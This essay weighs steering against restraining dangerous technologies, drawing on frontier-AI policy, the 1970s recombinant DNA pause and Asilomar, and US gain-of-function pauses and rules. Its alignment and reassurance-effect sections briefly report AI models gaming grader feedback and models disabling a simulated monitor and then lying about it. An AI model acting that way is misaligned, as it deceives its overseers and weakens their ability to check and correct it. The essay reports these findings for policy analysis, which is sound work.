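# Steering a technology or restraining it: what history, models and experiments say about catastrophic AI risk

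## What steering and restraint mean, and what is disputed

A society that fears a technology can change how people build and use it so that it does less harm, as with seat belts, or it can slow, limit or stop it, as with a car-free city centre. Societies do some of both with most technologies. People disagree about whether work that makes a technology safer also helps a society to limit it, or makes limits less likely. The question has practical importance for artificial intelligence (AI), because a large research effort to make AI systems safer runs alongside the calls of 2026 to slow or halt their development.

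### Frontier AI, alignment and catastrophic risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can do many kinds of task, unlike one that only plays chess or ranks search results. The frontier moves as systems improve, so lawmakers who want a fixed test tend to measure the computing power used in training. For example, *California SB 53* (2025), a state law archived by AGORA, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, adaptable model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later rounds of training.

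Alignment is research and engineering meant to make AI systems reliably do what their developers or users intend. This is hard because developers train a model instead of writing out its behaviour line by line, and they cannot fully predict what the training will produce. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which training can go wrong. The reward may be a poor stand-in for the real aim. In one experiment, AI systems that received feedback on their answers grew more persuasive to the people grading them, but their answers were right no more often than before. The model may also draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

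Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. The California law uses a much lower threshold, a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage, so a person can support its precautions and still think extinction far-fetched. Experts disagree about the larger danger. Bengio and colleagues report that some find extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Sceptics have little reason to support a halt, which is why most of the argument about steering and restraint is between people who already take the danger seriously.

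### Kinds of restraint

Steering means changing how people build or use a technology so that it does less harm, while development goes on. Alignment research is steering, and so is the California law's demand that large developers publish their safety plans. Restraint means slowing, capping, pausing or banning the development or use of a technology. Some measures do both. For example, a rule that a model must pass a safety test before a company may release it holds back the release and also shapes the design. Usage varies. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, uses "capability restraint" in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* to mean a society's ability both to steer and to restrain.

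Forms of restraint differ in how long they last. A delay only makes a technology arrive later. A moratorium is a temporary stop, usually with an end date or a condition for lifting it, and a permanent ban has neither. Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), reserves "restraint" for decisions to withhold a technology indefinitely and treats delay as milder. Duration matters in practice because a moratorium needs a plan for ending it and a ban needs permanent enforcement.

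Restraints also differ in what they restrict. A government can forbid certain research, allow it but forbid deployment, or cap its scale, for instance by limiting the computing power used to train one model. Each option leaves gaps. A limit on deployment does not protect against laboratory accidents, and a cap on computing power does not stop researchers from getting more out of the same machines.

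Pauses also differ in who stops. In a unilateral pause, one company or country stops without waiting for the others. Carlsmith, in a later essay of the same series, distinguishes two forms. A developer that is ahead can "burn a lead", using its head start to work on safety without falling behind, but only for as long as the lead lasts. Or it can drop out of the race, but the remaining developers still pose the danger. In a coordinated pause, several companies or countries stop together under an agreement or a law. A national law binds every company in the country, but to other countries the pause is still unilateral.

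Carlsmith uses invented numbers to show that rivals need not always race. Suppose the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) first and 60% if your rival does, and that the eventual risk is 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, you do better to rush too, since that lowers the risk by ten points and you prefer your own victory. If the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and few benefits of winning would justify that. Each side's best move depends on the other's, so both racing and both waiting can be stable. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Carlsmith concedes that a player who does not believe in the danger will rush regardless.

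### Differential technological development and relinquishment

Differential technological development is a middle course between letting a technology develop freely and banning it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term in *Existential Risks* (2002) for a strategy of delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the hazards of others.

Bostrom reached this position because he doubted that bans would work. If a feasible technology has large commercial potential, he argued, it is probably impossible to keep everyone from developing it, because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. Bans are hardest to enforce on technologies that need no rare materials or large factories. Imperfect enforcement may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but if the technology is a tiny machine that copies itself in the wild,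 a single breach could be fatal.

People can still influence how fast and in what order technologies arrive. In biology, Bostrom would promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and hold back biological weapons for as long as possible. The same paper also has a scenario that relies much more on restraint. A laboratory has built an "assembler", a device that makes a large range of structures atom by atom, and dangerous self-copying machines turn out to be much easier to build than a defence against them. Bostrom would limit the uses of assemblers, under thorough monitoring, until reliable countermeasures are in place, and would force unwilling countries to take part.

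The strategy depends on sorting technologies into dangerous and protective ones, and AI is hard to classify. In 2002 Bostrom put superintelligence among the technologies to hasten, reasoning that humanity would have to face its dangers eventually and that it could help with other threats. People who now want AI slowed would put it among the dangerous ones. Bostrom's case against bans also fits AI imperfectly, because frontier AI is close to the kind of technology he exempted. It needs huge amounts of computing power, and Carlsmith points out that the supply of the most advanced chips depends on a few companies with very expensive equipment.

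Two years before Bostrom's paper, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, reached a starker conclusion in Wired (2000). He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms) and robotics, above all because their products might copy themselves. He rejected defensive "shields" because he thought they would generally come too late and that building them would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they were meant to stop. The nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler, for example, had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, and Joy objected that it could attack the biosphere itself. "The only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment," Joy wrote, meaning limits on the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Such limits restrain research itself, long before it leads to any product.

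Joy's model was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons, which the 1972 and 1993 treaties on biological and chemical weapons built on. This precedent is weaker than he made it sound, because the 1972 treaty lacked effective verification, as Carlsmith notes, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years. Joy did see verification as the hard part. A ban is harder to verify the more closely the forbidden work resembles legitimate work, and he expected the new technologies to mix commercial and military uses far more than nuclear technology had.

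The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) replied within months in *Promise and Peril* that these developments were inevitable and that the right response was ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Joy doubted that defences could keep up, while Bostrom and Kurzweil doubted that prohibitions could hold. Both doubts may be correct, in which case neither steering nor restraint is enough alone.

### Complements, substitutes and displacement

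Three claims about steering and restraint are easy to confuse. One is that they are complements, meaning that each makes more of the other worthwhile or feasible. For example, closing a weak bridge lets engineers strengthen it, and drivers put up with the closure because they can see the repair going on.

Another claim is that steering and restraint are substitutes, so that each reduces the need for the other, as good sun cream reduces the need to stay in the shade. People who call alignment a substitute for a pause often skip the separate question of whether alignment is good enough to replace a pause altogether.

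Displacement occurs when steering crowds out restraint that was still needed. The same person puts on a weak sun cream, feels protected, stays out all afternoon and burns. Unlike substitution, which can be sensible, displacement is a loss by definition. To establish displacement, a critic of alignment research must therefore show both that the research weakened support for limits or the chance of getting them, and that the limits were still necessary.

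### Five ways the two strategies interact

Restraint can allow more time for steering. Carlsmith compares AI development to an expedition into a cave where toxic slime covers parts of the rock. The explorers need a heat-lamp to melt the slime, a flashlight to see where it is, and the ability to stand still until the way is clear. In the simple model behind this comparison, every developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful system it has built, and a safety range, the most powerful system it could build safely. Alignment research extends the range, and restraint keeps the frontier from exceeding it. But if alignment research needs experiments on advanced systems, the time gained from a halt that forbids them is much less useful.

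Steering can also supply the test for lifting restraint. One candidate is the safety case, which Bengio and colleagues define as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. A company would submit its case to a neutral regulator, which would approve or refuse the next step. Without such a test, a moratorium can end only on a date set in advance or when political support for it runs out. The arrangement is harder between rival states, because an inspector who can judge the safety case may also learn the system's secrets. Carlsmith suspects that governments are less likely to adopt a halt with no provision for approving further development, but admits the point is not obvious, because a plain stop is simpler to agree on.

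The reassurance effect works against these two helpful effects. It is displacement that works through belief, in which people think someone is handling the danger and stop supporting limits. Joy describes a similar experience. Drexler's book on nanotechnology gave him "a sense of calm" in the 1980s, and when he reread it more than ten years later, he was dismayed at how little he remembered of its long section on dangers. But he had been calmed by the promise of abundance, not by any safeguard, so the story is only suggestive. Safety research can just as easily alarm people. For example, Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which AI models disabled a simulated monitoring system and then produced false statements about what they had done.

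The acceleration effect occurs when safety work makes a technology more useful or more acceptable and so speeds its development. It can occur even if nobody is mistaken. Bengio and colleagues observe that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and impede adoption, which they give as a reason to manage the risks. For someone who wants slower development, the same observation is a warning, because distrust was slowing development. A related effect is risk compensation, in which people take more risk because an activity has become safer. A driver with better brakes may drive faster, and a developer with better safeguards might build a more dangerous system sooner.

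Finally, steering and restraint compete for the same people and money. A researcher can't spend the same hours on alignment and on designing a treaty. Some advocates of restraint want people concerned about AI safety to give up technical alignment work almost entirely. Carlsmith disagrees, and argues that people should compare how much good a little more effort would do in each area, not which strategy is more likely to succeed. The competition is also only partial, because a company that drops out of the race can move staff and computers to safety research.

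Different kinds of evidence bear on these effects. Historical cases such as recombinant DNA, gain-of-function research and ozone chemicals, and larger collections of cases, are mainly evidence about time and tests, because they show what people did with a pause and what ended it. Formal models of timing estimate the value of the time gained by a pause, while models of races address risk compensation. Experiments on public support can measure reassurance directly. The record of the AI industry is the best place to look for acceleration. Both that record and the arguments among people who want AI slowed are evidence about the competition for people and money.

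## Recombinant DNA: a pause that ended in safety rules

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists have joined from different sources outside a living cell. In the early 1970s a few laboratories found an easy way to make it using restriction enzymes, proteins that cut DNA at particular points. These cuts can leave "sticky" ends, which allow two pieces cut by the same enzyme to join. A researcher would cut open a plasmid (a small ring of DNA separate from a bacterium's chromosome), splice in a gene from another organism and put the ring back into a bacterium. Each time the bacterium divided, it copied the foreign gene too.

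The scientists who developed recombinant DNA techniques stopped some of their own experiments before anyone was harmed. They resumed most of them on the condition that they made the work safer. The case is therefore a good example of steering and restraint used together.

### From one postponed experiment to a worldwide pause

Donald Fredrickson, who directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) during most of the controversy, recounts how it began in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. The microbiologist Robert Pollack phoned to object, fearing that the hybrid would end up in *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg postponed that part of the work.

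The worry had some basis in lab practice. Many molecular biologists had little training in handling germs, and researchers still moved cultures by sucking them into a glass tube, with a cotton plug between the liquid and the mouth. But millions of people had already received SV40 by accident in contaminated polio vaccine, and nobody had detected a change in their cancer rates.

In 1973 Herbert Boyer told a scientific meeting that he and Stanley Cohen had joined two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the danger, and the Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 *Science* published the resulting one-page letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in which Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance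 to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. Other work could continue, though the signatories asked colleagues to think carefully before splicing animal DNA into bacteria.

The signatories wrote that the deferral would last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better "or until adequate methods are developed for preventing their spread", so either evidence or steering could end it. They asked NIH to set up a committee to work on both, and proposed an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

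Scientists everywhere complied, although many disliked the request, as Berg and Singer (1995) recall in *The recombinant DNA controversy*.

### Asilomar and the vote to resume

About 150 people, nearly all of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. They had to decide, with little data, whether to end the pause. By Fredrickson's account, the meeting was bad-tempered. A working group on plasmids presented a long, strict classification of experiments, and James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, called for an end to the moratorium without such restrictions. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months.

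The British biologist Sydney Brenner did the most to get the meeting moving again. He promoted biological containment, which means designing the bacteria, plasmids and viruses used in experiments so that they cannot survive outside the laboratory. The idea was not entirely new, but it offered a way to resume work that strict physical precautions alone would have blocked. One group of virus specialists stayed up that night and by morning had a design for a safer carrier virus.

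The next evening a panel of lawyers described how researchers might be sued for negligence or regulated by the government. The scientists became more determined to reach an agreement of their own. On the last morning Brenner proposed the wording, "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Nearly everyone raised a hand in favor. Only four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, voted against the full provisional statement. The next day a new NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

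The final *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in June 1975, set out a principle that shaped what followed. Containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, starting high and changing as knowledge improved. The organisers expected weakened bacteria and viruses to make the work safer "by many orders of magnitude".

They also made these organisms a condition for resuming much of the work. Berg and colleagues had asked scientists to defer two types of experiment, one of which was joining animal-virus DNA to bacterial carriers. Scientists could now do this again, but in most cases only in hosts that had been shown to grow poorly outside the laboratory. The same condition applied to DNA fragments from mammals and birds. Such hosts were still under development in February 1975, so the vote that "the pause is over" changed little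 for these experiments until somebody had built a suitable bacterium.

### How containment worked

NIH turned the Asilomar principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes their two scales, one for the laboratory and one for the organism.

The laboratory scale ran from P1 to P4. P1 meant ordinary good practice, and P2 added some special procedures and equipment. A P3 laboratory had lower air pressure than the rest of the building, so that air flowed in and not out. P4 laboratories, for the most dangerous work, had airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out.

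The scale for organisms ran from EK1 to EK3, named after K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had grown for decades. EK1 was ordinary K-12 with a suitable plasmid or virus as carrier. K-12 already survives poorly in the human bowel, and the permitted plasmids could not transfer themselves to other bacteria. For EK2, researchers had to weaken the bacterium, the carrier or both, for example by breeding a strain that needed a nutrient it would not find in nature, or one that bile salts would kill. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, no more than about one EK2 bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. EK3 was an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals.

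Each permitted experiment had a level on both scales, so that one barrier would hold if the other failed. The table gives the levels for "shotgun" experiments, in which a researcher cuts up all of an organism's DNA and inserts the fragments without knowing which genes they contain.

| Source of the DNA | Laboratory | Organism |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria in the lowest hazard class that swap genes with *E. coli* in nature | P1 | EK1 |
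| Plants that are neither toxic nor diseased | P2 | EK1 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 | EK2 |
| Birds, and mammals other than primates | P3 | EK2 |
| Primates | P3 or P4 | EK3 with P3, EK2 with P4 |

The ranking reflected a guess about danger. Primate DNA ranked highest because its genes might be active in people and primate tissue might harbour viruses that infect them. Researchers could drop one step on either scale if they used a single purified fragment and could show that it was free of harmful genes. Bird DNA would then need P2 with EK2, or P3 with EK1. Laboratories could therefore use a safer bacterium instead of a more expensive building, which gave them a strong reason to develop one.

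Six kinds of experiment remained off limits whatever the precautions:

- using DNA from dangerous disease organisms or from the riskier tumour viruses
- deliberately cloning genes for potent toxins, such as those of botulism or diphtheria
- making plant diseases more virulent or able to infect more species
- giving microbes a drug resistance they would not acquire naturally, if that could undermine treatment
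- releasing any organism with recombinant DNA into the environment
- growing more than ten litres of a culture known to make a harmful product, unless the NIH committee granted an exception.

By January 1977 NIH had certified its first EK2 systems. One was χ1776, a strain that Roy Curtiss and his colleagues at the University of Alabama had built. Curtiss had been among the strongest supporters of the 1974 letter and had stopped his own work on new plasmids in response. Nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system, so shotgun experiments with primate DNA were possible only in the very few P4 laboratories.

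NIH officials openly acknowledged in the draft environmental study that accompanied the guidelines, *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), that confidence in the rules rested "essentially upon the judgment of scientists". The scientists believed that escape was very unlikely and that an escaped organism would probably do no serious harm, but they had little experimental data on either point.

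### A second moratorium, in Cambridge

The guidelines did not end the dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard University was planning a special laboratory for the work. On 7 July 1976 the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment. *Current Opinion* (1976), by local members of the radical scientists' group Science for the People, welcomed the public debate but objected that experiments in the lower containment classes could continue. The members argued that the line between the classes rested on opinions about "higher" and "lower" organisms, not on measurements.

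The council also appointed a review board of citizens, none of whom did scientific research. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, the board heard 75 hours of testimony and concluded unanimously in January 1977 that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, wanted to extend the moratorium by another 90 days, but Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* reports that the council gave him 30.

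In February the council passed the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) by nine votes to none. It required an EK2 host for every P3 experiment and banned any experiment that NIH thought needed stricter containment than that combination. Institutions had to try to detect laboratory bacteria living in their workers' guts. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure. If NIH later lowered the containment level for an experiment, a city committee had to approve the change before it applied in Cambridge.

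The pattern was the same as at Asilomar, though this time elected politicians and ordinary citizens were in charge. They paused the contested work, spent some months studying the risks, and then replaced the pause with containment rules, including the use of EK2 bacteria.

### The rules relax

NIH relaxed its guidelines more slowly than many scientists wanted. It had promised to review them every year, but the 1976 text had no clear procedure for changing them, and NIH didn't issue the first major revision until December 1978. After that it loosened the rules quickly. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that in January 1980 NIH lowered the laboratory requirements for many experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the host in about 80% of all studies, and in July 1981 exempted work with K-12 from the guidelines.

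Some scientists wanted to go further and turn the guidelines into a voluntary code. The NIH committee discussed a proposal to do this in April 1981, before that exemption. It came from Allan Campbell and David Baltimore, a signer of the 1974 letter. In February 1982 the committee instead voted 17–3 to keep the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH money and to require prior review of certain experiments.

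The bioethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the committee, estimated in a foreword to Fredrickson's later memoir that Asilomar and the NIH rules together had set the field back by two or three years at most.

### What the pause achieved

Berg and Singer take the favourable view of this history, that a short pause gave scientists time to devise safeguards and to learn that the danger was smaller than they had feared. Twenty years later, they could point to millions of experiments with no documented hazard to public health. They recommended that officials treat other uncertain risks the same way, starting with strict rules and relaxing them as knowledge grows.

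The dates support only part of this. The seven months between the letter and the vote produced very little evidence about the hazard. In the *Summary Statement*, the organisers still called the hazard "extremely difficult" to evaluate and listed unanswered basic questions, such as how long laboratory bacteria survive in nature. The scientists used the pause to agree on how to resume research. Evidence accumulated afterwards, while research continued under containment. It was only in 1977, at a conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, that scientists concluded there was no serious risk of K-12 turning into a dangerous gut bacterium.

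A longer halt might not have produced that evidence any sooner, because researchers needed experiments to find out how dangerous the experiments were. Even the containment rules, Fredrickson writes in his memoir, "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". Carlsmith similarly warns that a halt on AI is worth less if safety research needs the forbidden systems.

Still, steering and restraint clearly helped each other here. Biological containment gave cautious scientists a reason to accept a restart, and their colleagues built weakened bacteria because the rules barred ordinary ones from the riskier work. Without any restraint, few laboratories would have bothered with a fragile strain like χ1776 when ordinary K-12 was easier to grow.

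It is much harder to say whether containment protected anyone. If recombinant bacteria are as harmless as they now appear, there would have been no disaster even without rules. The good news also made the later decisions easy, so we don't know whether scientists would have kept the restrictions, or gone back to a full stop, if the evidence had been bad. Nor can we learn from one success how often such pauses succeed. That would require comparing many technologies.

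### What the containment question left out

A less favourable reading of Asilomar focuses on which question the conference chose to address. On the third day, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, whose signatories included well-known bacterial geneticists. The signatories wrote that they did not believe molecular biologists were "capable of wisely regulating this development alone" and asked for the moratorium to continue until the public could take a real part in the decision. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

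Scholars later developed this criticism, including the historian Susan Wright, the policy researcher Sheldon Krimsky, who had sat on the Cambridge review board, and J. Benjamin Hurlbut, who studies the relation between science and democracy. They argued that scientists, by defining the problem as one of containment, had already decided what counted as a problem, and had left other people, or no one, to deal with weapons, commercial control and the question of who should decide.

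This description of the conference is right, and the organisers hardly deny it. Berg chose the final list of participants himself. Berg and Singer write that leaving out the ethical and legal questions was "deliberate", partly because time was short and partly because the applications seemed too remote to discuss.

After 1975, more people had a say in the debate. Congressional committees held long hearings, Cambridge gave the decision to a citizens' board and its council, and in December 1978 the government added 14 members to the NIH committee, six of them from outside biology. The Cambridge board's verdict suggests that a broader membership would not have changed the safety rules much. But the council had asked the board about hazards, so its verdict is weak evidence of what citizens would have decided if asked about a wider range of issues.

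The critics have a stronger case on commerce. The federal guidelines never bound private companies. A 1980 Senate bill would have required people outside the NIH system only to notify the government of their genetic engineering work, and Congress did not act on it. Companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly submitted their plans voluntarily. Stanford and the University of California held a patent on one of the main techniques, developed by Cohen and Boyer, who had both signed the 1974 letter. In June 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that inventors could patent engineered life forms. As far as anyone knows, none of this made the work more dangerous, but it determined who would profit, and the containment rules did not affect that.

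Weapons are the most serious omission, because containment does not prevent deliberate misuse. Even a weapons laboratory wants to contain its microbes until it uses them. In June 1982 the NIH committee considered banning the use of recombinant DNA for biological warfare but decided against it, reasoning that the 1972 treaty already covered the subject. The Soviet Union was secretly breaking that treaty. However, a broader moratorium among university scientists probably would not have restrained a secret state programme. When scientists and scholars returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary, the agenda included biological weapons.

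Another test is whether the safety rules caused displacement, meaning that they weakened support for limits that were still needed. At first they did not, since the most ambitious proposals for restraint came after Asilomar. In 1977 members of Congress introduced bills that ranged from licensing laboratories to a total moratorium, and opponents of the research went to court for injunctions. The scientists' public warning seems to have alarmed people more than their precautions reassured them. Distillations magazine reports that when Berg was asked on television in March 1977 whether he regretted speaking out, he said he did not know what he would answer "if I had to do it over again".

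But by the end of 1978, none of those bills had reached the floor of either house. Berg and Singer count the absence of restrictive national legislation among the benefits of their approach, and a critic could quote the same sentence as evidence of a reassurance effect. We can't use the record to separate the two explanations, because the safety rules and the reassuring evidence arrived over the same few years. The question hardly matters for accidents, since stricter limits turned out to be unnecessary.

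### Why this pause was easy

Several conditions made the pause easier to arrange than it would be with most technologies. In 1974 only a limited number of laboratories could do the work, and the people who ran them knew one another. The letter's signatories included leading practitioners, who were giving up their own experiments. They asked for a pause on only two types of experiment, for what they expected to be several months. There was also nothing to sell yet, since the technique, as the organisers of Asilomar noted, had so far had no practical application.

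Public funding mattered most once rules replaced voluntary restraint. NIH and the National Science Foundation paid for most of the research, so a scientist who broke the guidelines risked losing the money needed to work at all. After Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without permission in 1980, NIH penalised him through his existing grants and restricted new ones for three years.

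That hold weakened as industry paid for a larger share of research. Walters reports that, for health research in general, federal spending in the United States roughly doubled between 1986 and 1995, to $13.4 billion, while industry spending tripled, to $18.6 billion, and overtook it. Government funding gives even less control over frontier AI, because private companies build most of it and would not have to stop if a government agency withdrew a research grant.

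## Gain-of-function research: repeated pauses and case-by-case review

The U.S. Government (2014) used the term "gain-of-function research" broadly, for any research that modifies a biological agent so that it does something new or does something better. Much of this work is uncontroversial. For example, Discover's *NIH to Resume Funding Controversial 'Gain-of-Function' Research* mentions vaccine strains that researchers alter to get a higher yield. The controversy is about a much smaller class of experiments, in which researchers make a virus that might cause a pandemic deadlier or better at spreading between mammals.

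In 1974, scientists working with recombinant DNA feared making something dangerous by mistake, and they could reduce the danger by using a weakened bacterium. But in gain-of-function research, a virologist who wants to know what would make a flu virus spread among people deliberately makes a dangerous virus. Weakening it may defeat the purpose of the experiment, so safety depends mostly on laboratory containment, training and the decision whether to do the experiment.

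Scientists or the US government have halted some gain-of-function research three times since 2012. The halts led to new procedures for deciding which experiments to fund, but people still disagree about whether the most dangerous ones are worth doing.

### The bird flu experiments and the voluntary halt

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that sometimes infects people, often fatally, but rarely spreads between them. In 2011 two research groups announced that they had made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets (Akst, *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*). Virologists use ferrets because the animals catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one group, at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

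After an outcry, H5N1 researchers agreed to pause their work for about a year, until January 2013. A month later, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, the US government issued two documents with new rules for research on H5N1 and certain other pathogens and toxins. As in 1974, a small group of specialists had stopped voluntarily, and rules for resuming soon followed. But this pause covered only one virus, and the argument soon spread to others.

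### The funding pause of 2014

In 2014 two American government laboratories had safety lapses, one with anthrax and one with bird flu. A few months later, on 17 October, the White House stopped new federal money for some gain-of-function work. The announcement (U.S. Government, 2014) covered projects that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza or the coronaviruses SARS and MERS more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible among them, by the respiratory route. Researchers could still study natural strains. Officials asked scientists with existing federal money or other funding to stop such work voluntarily. The head of a funding agency could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

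During the pause, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal advisory committee, was to assess the risks and benefits and draft recommendations, which scientists would then discuss at a conference. The government wanted the assessment to compare these experiments with safer ways of getting the same knowledge. It expected the process to take less than a year, but the pause lasted three years and two months.

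The pause would end when the government adopted a new policy on gain-of-function research, and nobody had to show first that the experiments were safe enough or that their benefits were real. In January 2017 the White House published guidance recommending that agencies set up a review process before funding work that might enhance a potential pandemic pathogen. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, noted that adopting the guidance would satisfy the requirement for lifting the pause. HHS published its review framework on 19 December 2017, and NIH lifted the pause the same day.

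The pause was also incomplete. Francis Collins, then the director of NIH, told reporters that it initially stopped 21 proposed studies and that 10 of them later received funding through exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Either the original definition covered a lot of urgently needed work, or officials granted exemptions generously. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported that projects still on hold in December 2017 could resume if they passed the new review. Kawaoka planned to propose experiments that the pause had prevented, and Fouchier hoped to resubmit bird flu proposals that NIH had approved before 2014 and then put on hold.

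### How the review worked

The 2017 framework covered "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", meaning germs likely to be highly transmissible and virulent that researchers had made more so. An independent panel of experts examined a proposal's safety, ethics, risks and benefits before HHS considered it, according to BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017).

To get funding, researchers had to satisfy several criteria. The work had to be scientifically sound, and the pathogen had to be a credible source of a future human pandemic. The potential benefits to society had to justify the risks, and there could be no feasible, safer method that would answer the question equally well.

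Critics objected to the last two criteria. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, pointed out that officials did not have to find that the benefits outweighed the risks, and called the standard "insufficient to protect the public". Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, considered the requirement to look for safer alternatives a loophole. Only a dangerous experiment can answer some questions, such as whether a natural strain could evolve to become very contagious. A researcher who asks such a question automatically meets the criterion, however little the answer is worth. The comparison of risks and benefits was supposed to catch these cases, but it depended on the judgement of officials whose department also paid for the research.

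Even so, Lipsitch called the framework "a small step forward" because it made the evaluation a formal process. Collins said it was "just a way of regularizing the process", since NIH had continued to assess and fund some of these experiments throughout the pause.

### What the review missed

The review applied only to research funded by HHS. Lipsitch wanted the moratorium extended to privately funded experiments, but neither the pause nor the framework covered them. Federal funding gave American officials some influence abroad, and Fouchier's group in the Netherlands also had to wait. But a foreign laboratory with other funding could continue.

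Definitions caused as much trouble, because officials had to decide in advance what an experiment could reasonably be expected to produce. The best-known dispute concerns NIH-funded experiments with hybrid bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, China. An NIH committee decided that the experiments did not meet the definition in the 2014 pause. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, from the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know, reports that some of the hybrids later proved more infectious and more harmful in mice carrying human genes, and that critics accused officials of misleading the public. These viruses were only distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19, so the episode is much better evidence about how NIH applied its definition than about the origin of the pandemic.

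In 2022 a similar dispute arose over a modified COVID virus at Boston University. NIH rebuked the university for not asking permission. Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022) explains that the modified virus killed fewer mice than the original, though headlines described a deadly new strain. But a review system works poorly if a university and its funder cannot agree on whether an experiment needs review.

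### From review to prohibition

The pandemic made gain-of-function research a political issue. In May 2024 the White House issued a policy that combined the rules for enhanced pathogens with those for "dual use" research, whose results could also help someone make a weapon. The policy required special review of more studies than before, though fewer than an earlier draft had proposed, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

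The two camps came closest to agreement over this policy. In *The New York Times* (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024), Lipsitch gave it an A minus because he found it clearer than the old guidance, but he complained that the government would still tell the public little about the research it evaluated. Scientists who had warned against impeding useful virus research were also largely optimistic. In January 2025 NIH published instructions for complying with the policy.

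On 5 May 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement policy and suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. NIH then ended support for such work in certain foreign countries and suspended support for the rest, according to a notice quoted by the University of Maine. The deadlines passed without a new policy. By September, critics of the research who had welcomed the order told Reason (2025) that they doubted the administration would impose meaningful limits.

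The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), finally came on 20 July 2026. It superseded both the 2017 guidance and the 2024 policy, and it is the first policy to refuse federal money outright to a defined class of gain-of-function experiments. NIH's current director, Jay Bhattacharya, argued that funding agencies would no longer be able to evaluate their own work.

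| | 2017 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Organisms | Enhanced pathogens that could cause a human pandemic | Any microbe or biological toxin that can harm people, animals, plants or materials |
| Most dangerous work | HHS may fund it after review | Agencies may not fund it |
| Reviewer | A panel and officials within HHS | One independent body for the whole government, which reviews borderline work |
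| Privately funded work | Outside the framework | Institutions with federal life-science money must report it every year; others need not |
| Work abroad | Covered only if HHS pays | No federal money for work in "countries of concern"; risk checks elsewhere |

The policy defines the banned class by seven outcomes, which include making an agent more harmful (this also covers creating mirror bacteria), making it more transmissible, helping it evade immunity or treatment, and recreating an extinct one. A researcher who unexpectedly produces one of these outcomes must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that fails to recognise and report it can lose current funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

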